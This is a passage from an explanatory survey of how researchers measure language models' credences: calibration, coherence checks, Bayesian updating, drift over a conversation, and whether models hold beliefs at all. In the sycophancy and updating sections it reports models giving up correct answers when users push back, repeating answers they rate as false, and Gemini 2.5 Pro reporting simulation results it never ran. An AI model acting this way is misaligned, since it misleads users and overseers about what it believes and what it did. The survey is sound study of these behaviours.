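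Calibration is nevertheless some evidence that a readout measures a credence. An agent with a credence of 0.8 in each of 100 claims expects 80 of them to be true. If the agent is well informed and the readout reports its credences accurately, about 80 should be true. A readout unconnected to the agent's information would match the outcomes only by luck or through fitting. The evidence is strongest when the estimates also have high resolution, the claims are unfamiliar, and nobody has recalibrated the estimates or trained the model to state calibrated ones. A constant forecast has no resolution, and an imitator would need to work out how confident a well-informed person would be about each new claim, which takes much of the information that person would have.

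Questions that differ in difficulty for people and models would help to separate the two explanations. For example, few people can recall the fifth word of a given chapter of a novel, but a model may have memorised it. If a model's confidence on such questions tracks its own accuracy, imitation of human confidence is a poor explanation, and the model must have some information about its own reliability. It could still use that information to report its confidence without acting on it elsewhere.

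## Coherence: whether the estimates obey the rules of probability

Unlike calibration tests, coherence tests don't require researchers to know which claims are true, because the rules of probability restrict how credences in related claims fit together, whatever the facts are. Researchers can therefore test the coherence of forecasts whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

### A loss that doesn't depend on the facts

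A model with credences of 0.80 in the Danube claim and 0.30 in its negation is open to the Dutch book described earlier, because it would pay 1.10 for a pair of tickets that together return exactly 1. If its credences were 0.80 and 0.10 instead, someone could buy both tickets from it for 0.90 and collect 1. Neither loss shows which of the two credences is wrong.

De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no combination of bets guarantees a loss. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use this theorem to measure incoherence as the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. In the first example, a bettor with half a unit on each claim is guaranteed a profit of 0.05. To make the two probabilities coherent, at least one must change by 0.05 or more, and changing both by 0.05, to 0.75 and 0.25, is enough because they then sum to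 1.

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models how likely a share's next daily return was to fall within various ranges. They asked each of the 14 questions about a return in a separate conversation. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.002 for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although the models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence. Random variation explains little of gpt-oss-120b's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five repeats.

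The same test worked for a single day's return ten years ahead, where the average profit was 0.008.

### Six checks

| Check | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A claim and its negation sum to 1 | "The Danube is longer" and "The Danube is not longer" |
| Exhaustive options | Options of which exactly one is true sum to 1 | The Danube is longer, the Dnieper is longer, or they are equal |
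| Conjunction | "A and B" gets the credence in A times the credence in B given A | "The Danube is longer and flows into the Black Sea" |
| Entailment | A claim gets no more than anything it entails | "The Danube is longer" and "The Danube is at least as long" |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a claim get the same number | "The Danube is longer" and "The Dnieper is shorter" |
| Format | A yes/no question and a multiple-choice question agree | "Is the Danube longer?" and "Which is longer?" |

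The first four are rules of probability. The paraphrase and format checks follow from a credence being about a proposition rather than a sentence. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) defines such checks in a general form, with a logical relation between questions, a condition the answers must meet, and a measure of violation that is zero only when the answers meet it.

The rules of probability also require an estimate for a whole population to equal the weighted average of the estimates for its subgroups. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* reports that language models often break this rule, and that averaging their subgroup estimates gives better estimates than asking about the whole population directly. The models' direct answers therefore left out relevant information that their subgroup answers contained.

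A model may pass a famous test only because it has seen the test before. In the best-known conjunction test, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read a description of Linda that fits the stereotype of a feminist. They tend to judge, wrongly, that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a test of this kind to Jev, a closed model that TypeSafe built to return probabilities instead of text. Jev chose the right answer in all 500 replies to the original version and the wrong one in all 500 replies to an edited version.

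### Negation in three readouts

The most carefully controlled of these tests, in Li and colleagues' *Beyond Calibration*, compared Jev with two readouts of Qwen3.8-27B on 160 items, each with three possible labels. In 100 items, the model judged whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. In the other 60, it judged whether passages from a medical study supported the answer "yes", supported "no" or were inconclusive.

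For each of the three labels, the researchers asked the model whether the label applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. In a tenth question, they asked the model to choose among the three. The questions produced 480 pairs of a statement and its negation.

| Readout | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs more than 0.1 away | Average sum |
|---|---|---|---|
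| Qwen, first-token probability | 0.293 | 66.5% | 0.74 |
| Qwen, stated probability | 0.122 | 11.9% | 1.05 |
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 1.05 |

Qwen's first-token probabilities favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. Its stated probabilities more often favoured "yes" for both (47 pairs) than "no" for both (10 pairs). The weights and items were the same, so at least part of the incoherence must come from the readouts.

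The researchers considered three other explanations for the difference between Jev and Qwen's first-token readout:

- **Repeat noise.** Jev's answers vary slightly between identical requests. Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice and calculated that this variation alone would produce an average violation of 0.013, about a fifth of what they found.
- **Confidence.** A very confident system can look coherent because numbers near 0 and 1 leave little room for a violation. In the 253 pairs where the two systems gave the statement similar probabilities, the average violation was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen.
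- **Double negatives.** A model might misread "the label is not contradiction". Without the labels that themselves express a negative, Jev's violation was 0.057 and Qwen's rose to 0.385, so double negatives don't explain Qwen's poor result.

Jev did worse when there were more than two options. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so the probabilities of the three should sum to 1. Jev's summed to 1.14 on average when the researchers asked about each label separately, while Qwen's first-token probabilities summed to 0.71. Jev's average probability per label was therefore 0.38 instead of the one third that coherence requires, which shows that it tends to endorse whichever label the question names. Researchers can detect this tendency without knowing any of the right answers.

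The yes/no and multiple-choice formats also gave different probabilities for the same label, with an average difference of 0.09 for Jev and 0.13 for Qwen. Rescaling Jev's three yes/no probabilities to sum to 1 did not bring them closer to its multiple-choice probabilities. A decision threshold chosen for one format may therefore be wrong for the other.

The study covers one ordinary language model, with its reasoning switched off. Other models do better on negation. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, 2026) tested GPT-5 on questions about the 2020 American presidential election that people had answered in an earlier study. GPT-5's probabilities for complementary events summed to 1 almost perfectly. It still sometimes rated a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts, but never as more probable than both, which people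 sometimes do. The prompts asked GPT-5 to take on the age, sex, education and region of each human participant, so some of its errors may imitate human ones.

### Checks that a readout passes automatically

Matta and colleagues tested the conjunction and entailment rules on two-part questions, such as "Which sea does Europe's second-longest river flow into?" A model has to identify the river as the Danube and then name the Black Sea. If its confidence is 0.9 in the first step and 0.8 in the second given the first, its confidence in the whole answer should be 0.72. If the model is told that the river is the Danube, its confidence in the second step should be at least as high as its confidence in the whole answer without that information.

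The Qwen reasoning model stated near-certainty almost everywhere, which made stated confidence look coherent. On the conjunction test, stated confidence missed the product by only 0.06 on average, compared with 0.26 for answer frequency, because 1 × 1 = 1 whatever the questions are about. The near-certainty also kept violations of the entailment rule down to 4.9% of questions, compared with 31% for answer frequencies.

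The ranking reverses when the options are exhaustive. The model often gave several different answers to the same factual question and stated high confidence in each, so the sum of its stated confidences differed from 1 by an average of 5.1. Answer frequencies cannot fail this check because the shares of a single set of answers always sum to 1. A test of a readout is therefore useful only if the readout could fail it. Even a readout that passes every check may be uninformative, as the constant forecaster shows.

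For this reason, larger models can also seem more coherent than they are. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) found that coherence improved with size, but notes that at least part of the improvement came from larger models giving degenerate, overconfident answers.

The 31% figure probably overstates how incoherent the model is, for two reasons. The first is that violations can arise by chance. Matta and colleagues took 16 answers to each question. If a model's true answer frequency were 0.8 for both the full question and its second part, the frequencies measured from 16 answers each would be in the wrong order about 41% of the time.

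The second is that the entailment may not hold when the model gets the first step wrong. Suppose it thinks the Volga is Europe's second-longest river. It could be 95% confident that the answer is the Caspian Sea and, once told that the river is the Danube, only 80% confident that the answer is the Black Sea. These are credences in different claims, and neither claim entails the other.

### Incoherent beliefs or a faulty readout

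A violation shows that the model's credences are incoherent, that the readout doesn't measure them accurately, or both. Matta and colleagues suggest using paraphrases to test the readout's accuracy. Suppose a readout gives 0.80 to "The Danube is longer than the Dnieper" and 0.30 to its negation, which sum to 1.10. If both estimates stay the same however the sentences are worded, the problem is more likely to be in the credences than in the readout. If rewording the claim moves its estimate from 0.80 to 0.70, the estimate for the negation may also be off by 0.10 because of its wording.

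By this test, we can't confidently attribute the entailment violations to the model's beliefs, because its answer frequencies also differed by 0.16 between two wordings of the same fact. Its stated confidence differed by only 0.025, but stated confidence was nearly always close to 1, which left little room for a difference.

Li and colleagues didn't include paraphrases of the statements, but they described the same event in two ways, as "not X" and as "either Y or Z". Jev's probabilities for the two descriptions differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its negation violation of 0.064. Sensitivity to wording could therefore account for most of Jev's incoherence. Qwen's first-token probabilities differed by 0.106, far less than their violation of 0.293, so the paraphrase test would suggest that Qwen's beliefs are incoherent.

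However, Qwen's stated probabilities contradict that conclusion, because their violations were less than half as large and mostly in the opposite direction. The first-token readout gave too little probability to both descriptions of the event. A paraphrase test cannot reveal an error that affects every wording equally, so repeating it with a second readout makes it more informative.

### Updating on evidence

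The checks so far compare credences held at one time. Bayes' rule states how a credence should change when new evidence arrives. If *H* is the claim and *E* the evidence, then

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the claim. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.80 in the Danube claim, or odds of 4 to 1, and then reads that the Danube crosses more countries. If it considers this evidence three times as likely when the Danube is longer as when it isn't, its odds should rise to 12 to 1, a credence of about 0.92. A researcher can ask for the prior, the two likelihoods and the final credence in separate conversations and check whether they satisfy Bayes' rule. This check doesn't require knowing how long the rivers are or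 whether the likelihoods are sensible.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured this with token probabilities. In one example, a speaker names either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen as their favourite author, and the evidence is that they prefer reading "social observers". For two options *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> and evidence *x*, the expected and observed updates are

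$$\Delta_{\text{expected}}=\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)},\qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}}=\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two. The researchers calculated it from 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and preceding conversation, using base models with up to about 14 billion parameters. It rose with model size in nearly every case, for example from 0.66 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 0.74 for one with 8 billion.

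A correlation shows whether updates are proportional to what Bayes' rule requires, but not whether they are large enough. A model that always moved its log-odds half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. All the models moved too little. For the larger Llama model, the observed update grew by only 0.46 for each unit of expected update. The researchers don't know why, but they suspect it is related to how improbable the pieces of evidence were as text. Sentence order is another possible cause. The likelihoods come from texts that name the author first, while the final probabilities come from texts that give the evidence first. If people don't write the two orders equally often, even a perfect predictor of text could fail the test.

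Near-certainty can also make updating look coherent. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that GPT-4o and a Claude model reported final credences close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. But in one experiment, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, because the models assigned the evidence zero probability under one hypothesis. An infinite ratio raises any nonzero prior to 1, so these cases barely test whether the models follow Bayes' rule.

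If the four numbers don't fit, the cause may be a poor prior rather than a faulty update. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models inferring a coin's bias from a series of flips broadly followed Bayes' rule, and that most of their errors came from poor priors.

Whether a model's updates follow Bayes' rule can also depend on how it receives the evidence. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of having a model take evidence into account. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often gave better results on the task than exact Bayesian ones. This can happen when the probabilities being combined are inaccurate, for example because the model misjudges how strong the evidence is. The researchers therefore concluded that the models' probabilities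 described the world poorly.

Coherence also requires that an agent's current credence equal the average of the credences it expects to have later. This is called the martingale property, and testing it doesn't require any likelihoods. For example, someone with a credence of 0.80 may expect an atlas to raise it to 0.95 with probability 0.8 or lower it to 0.20 with probability 0.2, because the average is still 0.80. If they expected it to rise on average, they should have raised it already. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies this test to the probabilities a model assigns to its answers as it reads more of its own output. That output contains no new information about the world, so the model's credence shouldn't drift steadily in one direction.

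Developers can also train a model to update well. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend flights and must infer the user's preferences from earlier choices. A model trained to copy an ideal Bayesian assistant matched the assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a model trained on the flights users actually preferred. The first model's internal activity also encoded the assistant's beliefs more accurately, and altering that activity changed its recommendations to some extent. These internal results are better evidence than matching answers alone, but they come from one narrow task that the model was specially trained for.

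### One conversation or several

In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026), Filbry, Melo and Gal asked three models for probabilities of future events such as election results and film ratings. They tested whether equivalent descriptions of an event received the same probability, whether the probabilities of exhaustive options summed to 1, and whether any event received a higher probability than an event it entails. They tested each rule on ten scenarios.

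When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the related questions in one conversation, the violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario out of 30 for Gemma 4. It also fell for Qwen2.5, an older model without built-in reasoning. Andrews and Sarkar found a similar effect in gpt-oss-120b, whose incoherence almost disappeared when it answered all 14 questions about a share in one reply.

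A model that has just written 0.80 for the Danube claim can subtract it from 1 when asked about the negation. Coherence within a conversation therefore shows that the model can apply the rules of probability to its earlier answers. This is useful to someone who wants consistent forecasts, but it is weak evidence that the model had a credence before the first question. Agreement between separate conversations is better evidence, because the model has no earlier answer to copy. Filbry and colleagues interpret the lack of such agreement as a sign that the models have no lasting representation that all their answers draw on.

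In the tests of updating, models answering without reasoning departed from Bayes' rule after only a few pieces of evidence. With reasoning, they calculated the correct probabilities almost exactly when the problem supplied the prior and the likelihoods. When a problem needed a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported results from simulations it had not run, but it came close to the right answer once it could run code. These results show that a model can do Bayesian calculations when the problem calls for them, but its ordinary answers may still ignore Bayes' rule.

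### How much incoherence a single number can survive

People have beliefs even though they break all of these rules. GPT-5's election questions came from a study in which 1,451 Americans were each asked for 78 probabilities. Their answers for complementary events often didn't sum to 1, even when the questions were close together.

Imannezhad and colleagues describe a theory of human incoherence in which people have coherent credences but add noise when they report them, with more noise for complex events. If so, averaging many reports would help recover the single underlying credence. Alternatively, the credences themselves may be incoherent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* notes that an agent can really hold beliefs that do not form a valid probability distribution. Such an agent's reports and actions might match perfectly even though its credences in a claim and its negation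 sum to 1.1.

Incoherence therefore doesn't settle whether a model has beliefs, but it can show that no single number describes them. There is no agreed cut-off for how much incoherence rules out a single number. In practice, a researcher can convert the answers to all equivalent questions into estimates of the same credence and look at their range. If the model gives 0.80 for the Danube claim and 0.30 for its negation, the estimates are 0.80 and 0.70. On either estimate, a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true is worth buying at 0.60 and not at 0.90, but at 0.75 the decision depends on which question the researcher asked. It is therefore more honest to report the credence of such a model as "between 0.70 and 0.80" than as 0.75.

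Qwen's first-token readout goes well beyond that. When the label was "entailment", it gave an average of 0.11 to the statement that the label applied and 0.42 to the statement that it did not. The second number implies a credence of 0.58 that the label applied, so the two answers fall on opposite sides of one half. Averaging 0.11 and 0.58 would give about 0.35, which neither answer supports.

The pattern of the violations matters as well as their size. If a model adds about the same amount to the probability of every "yes", a researcher can estimate that amount and subtract it. Averaging over more questions reduces random errors. A single number is hardest to defend as a measure of belief when the gaps remain after averaging, vary from claim to claim and change which of two claims gets the higher probability. For example, if one wording gives the Danube claim a higher probability than a claim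 about the Volga and an equivalent wording reverses the order, the researcher can't say which claim the model believes more strongly.

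## How context and reasoning change the belief being measured

A model might give the Danube claim a probability of 0.80 in a fresh conversation and 0.60 after a user objects to it. These numbers conflict if they describe one credence at one time, but not if the model revised its credence or if the two conversations involve different believers. Researchers therefore have to decide what the credence belongs to before they combine or compare estimates.

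### Weights, instances and characters

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several candidates for what holds the beliefs. The most obvious is the model itself, meaning its architecture and weights, but the weights stay the same throughout a conversation, so they can't reflect a change of mind, and they produce very different behaviour in different contexts. Another candidate is an instance, the model as it runs on one conversation. A third is a persona, a stable character with broadly consistent beliefs and values, such as the helpful assistant that post-training produces. If the persona is the believer, then the believer changes when a user tricks the assistant into playing a villain halfway through a conversation.

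Beckmann and Butlin find instances more plausible than weights and consider personas a serious alternative. They argue for instances because more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. A model stores intermediate results for every token it processes and uses them when processing later tokens. In one experiment, a Claude model writing a rhyming couplet represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line ending in that word.

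How a researcher should sample depends on whether the belief is attributed to the weights, an instance or a persona. To estimate a credence for the weights, they would ask the question about the Danube in many contexts and average the results. They would have to choose which contexts to include, since the average may be different if many of them contain argumentative users. For an instance, they would keep the whole context fixed and repeat only the last question. For a persona, they would keep the character fixed and vary the rest of the conversation.

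When a model plays a character, its statements may change without any change in what it represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They scored statements with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Training the model on 300 in-character answers raised the score by only 0.05 for false claims that the figure would have believed. When challenged, the model stood by 14% of these claims. A more thorough form of character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model then stood by 62%. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

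How much context changes the measured belief also depends on the subject of the claim. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed role-play conversations to a Gemma model, including one in which an AI ends up describing itself as a god. The internal scores for questions about the conversation's topic reversed, while those for generic facts stayed roughly the same.

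### One case, several trains of thought

Two instances of a model can start from the same prompt and reach different conclusions because they reason differently. Smolin and Wilder measured this in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases from each of their three domains. Each model reasoned about each case five times without having to give a number. Smolin and Wilder then asked for a probability five separate times from the end of each reasoning trace, which produced 750 reports per model and domain.

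About half the variation in the reports on a case came from which trace the model had followed. The measure behind this figure is the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\text{variance between traces}}{\text{variance between traces}+\text{variance within traces}}$$

Suppose a model produces two equally common kinds of trace about the Danube. After one kind, it reports 0.80 and 0.90 equally often, and after the other, it reports 0.70 and 0.80 equally often. The averages are 0.85 and 0.75, each 0.05 from the overall average of 0.80, so the variance between traces is 0.05², or 0.0025. Each report is also 0.05 from the average for its trace, so the variance within traces is 0.0025 too, and the ICC is 0.5. The ICC would be 1 if every report matched the average for its trace, and 0 if all traces had the same average.

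The ICC measures the share of the variation that is between traces, not how large the variation is. Reports of 0.80 or 0.81 after some traces and 0.79 or 0.80 after others would also give an ICC of 0.5. The variation within traces is not necessarily noise, because the prompt for the probability asked the model to reason again before answering.

In a second run, Smolin and Wilder used 20 traces per case and gave all 16 prompts after each trace. Outputs generally predicted each other better when they came from the same trace, sometimes by a large margin. Outputs from different traces on the same case still had some predictive value for each other, which suggests that instances with the same weights tend to have similar beliefs. The run included neither of the GPT-5.6 models from the main study, so the same-trace advantage may differ in stronger models.

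These results affect how a researcher should divide a fixed number of queries among reasoning traces. If the goal is to estimate the model's average over traces and the ICC is 0.5, the formula for shared errors in repeated answers implies that 25 reports after one trace count as only about 1.9 independent reports. Five reports after each of five traces count as about 8.3, and one report after each of 25 traces counts as the full 25. To estimate the credence of one instance, however, all 25 reports should follow that instance's trace.

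The average over traces may not match the credence of any single instance. In the earlier example, traces ended near 0.99 or 0.01 and the average was about 0.79, but no instance had a credence near 0.79 after it finished reasoning. The average is still useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the next answer. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model lied needs the credence that the instance had when it made the statement. A probability requested before that instance reasoned would measure a different state.

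### The model's own earlier answers

An instance's context often includes answers it has already given. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models gave a higher P(True) to their own answers than to a user's. Models also reported more confidence in their own answers when asked directly, by an average of 0.18 in stated percentages and 0.27 in verbal grades converted to numbers. The closed model GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with gaps of 0.08 in P(True), 0.11 in percentages and 0.22 in grades. A tendency to flatter users would have raised confidence in the user's answers instead.

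Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each question's four options, in turn, as the model's own answer. Average confidence in the four options summed to between 198% and 315%, depending on how they asked. When they presented the options as the user's answers, the sums were between 135% and 243%, so changing the speaker reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it. They suggest that a model assumes it would not have given an answer without good reason, which would be sensible if the model had chosen the answer itself.

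Seeing its earlier answer also makes a model less likely to change it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then showed it a message about another model's answer, which could agree with Gemma's choice, disagree with it or be blank, and let Gemma choose again. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first choice and in 32.5% when the researchers replaced that choice with "xx".

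### When a user disagrees

Disagreement can be a good reason to change one's mind. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.80 in the Danube claim, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the Dnieper. By Bayes' rule, the model's odds should fall from 4:1 to about 1.7:1 (4 × 0.3/0.7), which is a credence of 0.63. Kumaran and colleagues calculated the correct change this way for each trial. The models they tested gave too much weight to opposing advice relative to supporting advice.

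Models also change their answers when the user offers no reason. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed between 4% and 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and between 15% and 34% when given a false counterclaim. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 18% of trials with a false counterclaim.

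In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the user's attitude from any answer the user supplied. The main test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model that had answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly.

| The user's next message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 |
| Objects without giving an alternative | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
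| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |

When the user supplied an answer, the model moved towards it, while an objection alone mostly made the model abandon correct answers. Some models are more susceptible than others. When the user both objected and supplied a wrong answer, Qwen lost 30 correct answers and Microsoft's Phi-4 lost 8.

After the user simply asked again, Qwen's stated confidence fell by 0.10 on average, while the typical probability of its answer's tokens rose by 0.14 and P(True) hardly changed. Tran concludes that these measures can't all be estimates of a single confidence. One reason is that a phrase becomes easier to predict once it has appeared in the conversation, so its token probabilities can rise without any change in credence.

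When the user objected and supplied a wrong answer, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average on questions where Qwen gave up a right answer. So Qwen seems to have repeated wrong answers that it did not rate as likely to be true. In such cases, a changed answer is poor evidence of a changed belief.

### Drift without new evidence

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as any change in what a model states or does after more text enters its context. This definition includes justified changes, such as learning a fact from a good atlas, as well as drift, which is change that no new evidence justifies.

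*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested for drift with a game of twenty questions. A model secretly chose one of ten numbers or named things, and a second model tried to identify it with yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation into a separate branch and asked the first model what it had chosen, so the question never entered the main game. The choice changed at least once in nearly every game. When the options were named things, it changed on 23% of turns for GPT-4o and 12% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reasoning lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 38% to 27% for named things but raised it from 38% to 54% for numbers.

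This is weak evidence that beliefs about rivers also drift. The model's weights can supply the same information about the Danube on every turn, but they contain no record of a choice made during one game. If the model never writes its choice down, it may pick a new option that fits its previous answers. The experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that an instance carries private commitments from turn to turn. Stored intermediate results could in principle preserve a choice, as they preserved "rabbit", but these models mostly failed to use them that way.

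Drift also occurs on ordinary questions. *From Drift to Coherence* had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all its previous answers in view. The average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The paper treats the settled probabilities as the model's underlying belief, but on one set of common-sense questions their accuracy was 50%, compared with 78% when the model answered directly. Starting the sequence with five independently sampled answers reduced the drift and restored accuracy to 78%. Settled probabilities may therefore reflect the answers that happen to be in the context.

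### Telling drift from learning

A model learns properly if its credence changes in the direction the evidence supports and by an appropriate amount. Reasoning can also change a credence legitimately, for instance when the model recalls a relevant fact. *Martingale Score* (2025) compares a model's belief at the start and end of its reasoning to test for the martingale property, which rules out predictable changes. If a model regularly becomes more confident in whichever river it initially leaned towards, the Danube or the Dnieper, its reasoning is entrenching first impressions.

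To judge how a model responds to new evidence, researchers need a standard for how much its credence should change. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, used the average forecasts of people on Metaculus as the standard. They compiled 1,613 pairs of a question and a dated news item, tested six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the human average.

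The models' stated forecasts moved in the same direction as the human average in only 22% to 35% of cases, and Yuan and colleagues describe the changes as much too small. The best model did better when the researchers asked it directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, matching people 49% of the time. Adding all the earlier news to the latest item generally didn't help.

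The scale probably accounts for some of this apparent insensitivity. The models had to state their forecasts as whole numbers from 1 to 10, so they could not express a rise from 60% to 65%. The human average is also an imperfect standard, because forecasters may have responded to news that the models never saw. The study is reasonable evidence that small models handle new information poorly, but it isn't evidence about current large models.

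### What to record

A reported credence needs enough detail for someone else to reproduce the state that the researcher measured:

- **Prompt:** the exact wording, the answer format and the temperature.
- **Role:** any character the model was playing, and whether the claim appeared as the user's or the model's own.
- **Reasoning setting:** how much reasoning the model could do, and whether the question came before or after it.
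- **Prior conversation:** the full text, including earlier answers, objections and evidence.
- **Number of runs:** the number of separate traces and the number of reports after each, along with the spread between and within traces.

For example, a researcher might sample 25 reasoning traces from the default assistant, at a temperature of 1 and with no earlier conversation, and record the probability it states for the Danube claim after each one. The researcher could then report the mean, 0.80, as the assistant's credence, along with these conditions. If all 25 probabilities had followed the same trace, the 0.80 would describe only the instance with that trace in its context.

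## Whether the estimates show that a model has credences

A researcher can record all these conditions and get calibrated, coherent estimates without knowing whether they measure a belief. In 2024, Keeling and Street defended three claims about this problem:

- Researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally.
- It is plausible that language models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
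- Even if models have credences, the usual techniques may not track them, so attributions based on those techniques could be generally false.

The first claim rules out two ways of avoiding the problem. "The model is 80% confident that the Danube is longer" can't be shorthand for a fact about the next token, because it describes confidence in a claim about rivers. It also isn't usually shorthand for a useful number that researchers have extracted from the model, because many of them say they want to make models honest, and a model can honestly report its confidence only if it has some.

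On whether models have credences, Keeling and Street set aside what models write about their own confidence, because a system trained to imitate people might write such things without having any confidence. They find it more promising to argue that credences best explain what models can do, such as navigating a place described in text. But statistical patterns in language might explain the same abilities. Probes can also predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, but they would give the same result for a model whose desires happened to match the facts. Also, a state that separates true statements from false ones need not come in degrees, as credences do.

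### The missing link between belief and output

Keeling and Street argue for the third claim by asking what mechanism connects a model's credence to each readout. A fuel gauge, for example, is evidence about the fuel in a tank because a float connects the needle to the fuel.

A model's stated confidence is sampled at random, so a model with a credence of 0.8 might write 75 or 90. Keeling and Street accept that many replies might cluster around the credence, as they might for a person. But someone still has to explain why they would cluster there rather than around a number that people often write. Someone also has to explain why answer frequencies would match the credence, even at a temperature that doesn't distort them. For token probabilities, we still lack a rule that converts the probabilities of words into a credence in a proposition.

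This argument doesn't show that any particular estimate is wrong, and the demand may be too strict. Physicists relied on thermometers long before they knew what heat was, partly because separate instruments agreed. Agreement between a model's token probabilities, how often it gives each answer, and the confidence it writes is weaker evidence, because the token probabilities determine the other two.

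### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the model because they doubt that its outputs are enough. An economist can make honesty profitable by paying people for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. That objection is weaker now that models act more autonomously, but the payment problem still affects every experiment with pretend bets. However, researchers can read all of a model's internal values, change one and rerun the model from the same starting point, which they can't do with a person.

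On this approach, a belief is an internal mark that labels a claim as true or false, or gives it a degree of confidence, and that helps determine the output. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each of which a mark can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the marks are mostly right about claims on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** the marks roughly obey logic and probability, stay the same when someone rewords a claim, and extend to compound claims.
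- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading the marks works for different subjects, such as rivers and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the marks to produce its output.

Accurate estimates are not enough to show that a model has credences. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that classified statements as true or false with high accuracy. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements to a set of common facts, the accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had probably detected a property that coincided with truth in the original statements. Coherence doesn't solve this problem, because estimates of a property such as "true and easy to verify" can also be coherent. There is also weak evidence against uniformity, since Marks and Tegmark found that the internal difference between true and false statements about cities could depend on whether the statements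 were worded positively or negatively.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the mark by altering it. Suppose a model is planning a boat trip along the longer of two rivers, and a researcher changes its mark for the claim that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper from true to false. If the mark is a belief, the model should now choose the Dnieper. The standard also applies to a model that lies, because misleading someone about the rivers requires information about which is longer.

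*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) draws on these standards to ask whether a model's explanation of a choice is connected to the structure of its behaviour or is merely plausible.

### When incoherence is a fault

Hofweber and colleagues reject the quick argument that models have beliefs because they answer questions correctly and so must know things, which requires believing them. Something can carry information without knowing it, as snow does when it holds tracks that show which animals passed by.

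They also distinguish things that are irrational, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, from things to which rationality doesn't apply, such as a toaster. A purely pre-trained model learns from text that contradicts itself, so contradictory outputs may mean that it has learned the text well. If later training rewards truthfulness, incoherence becomes a fault, because a suitable correction would always bring the model's credences closer to the truth.

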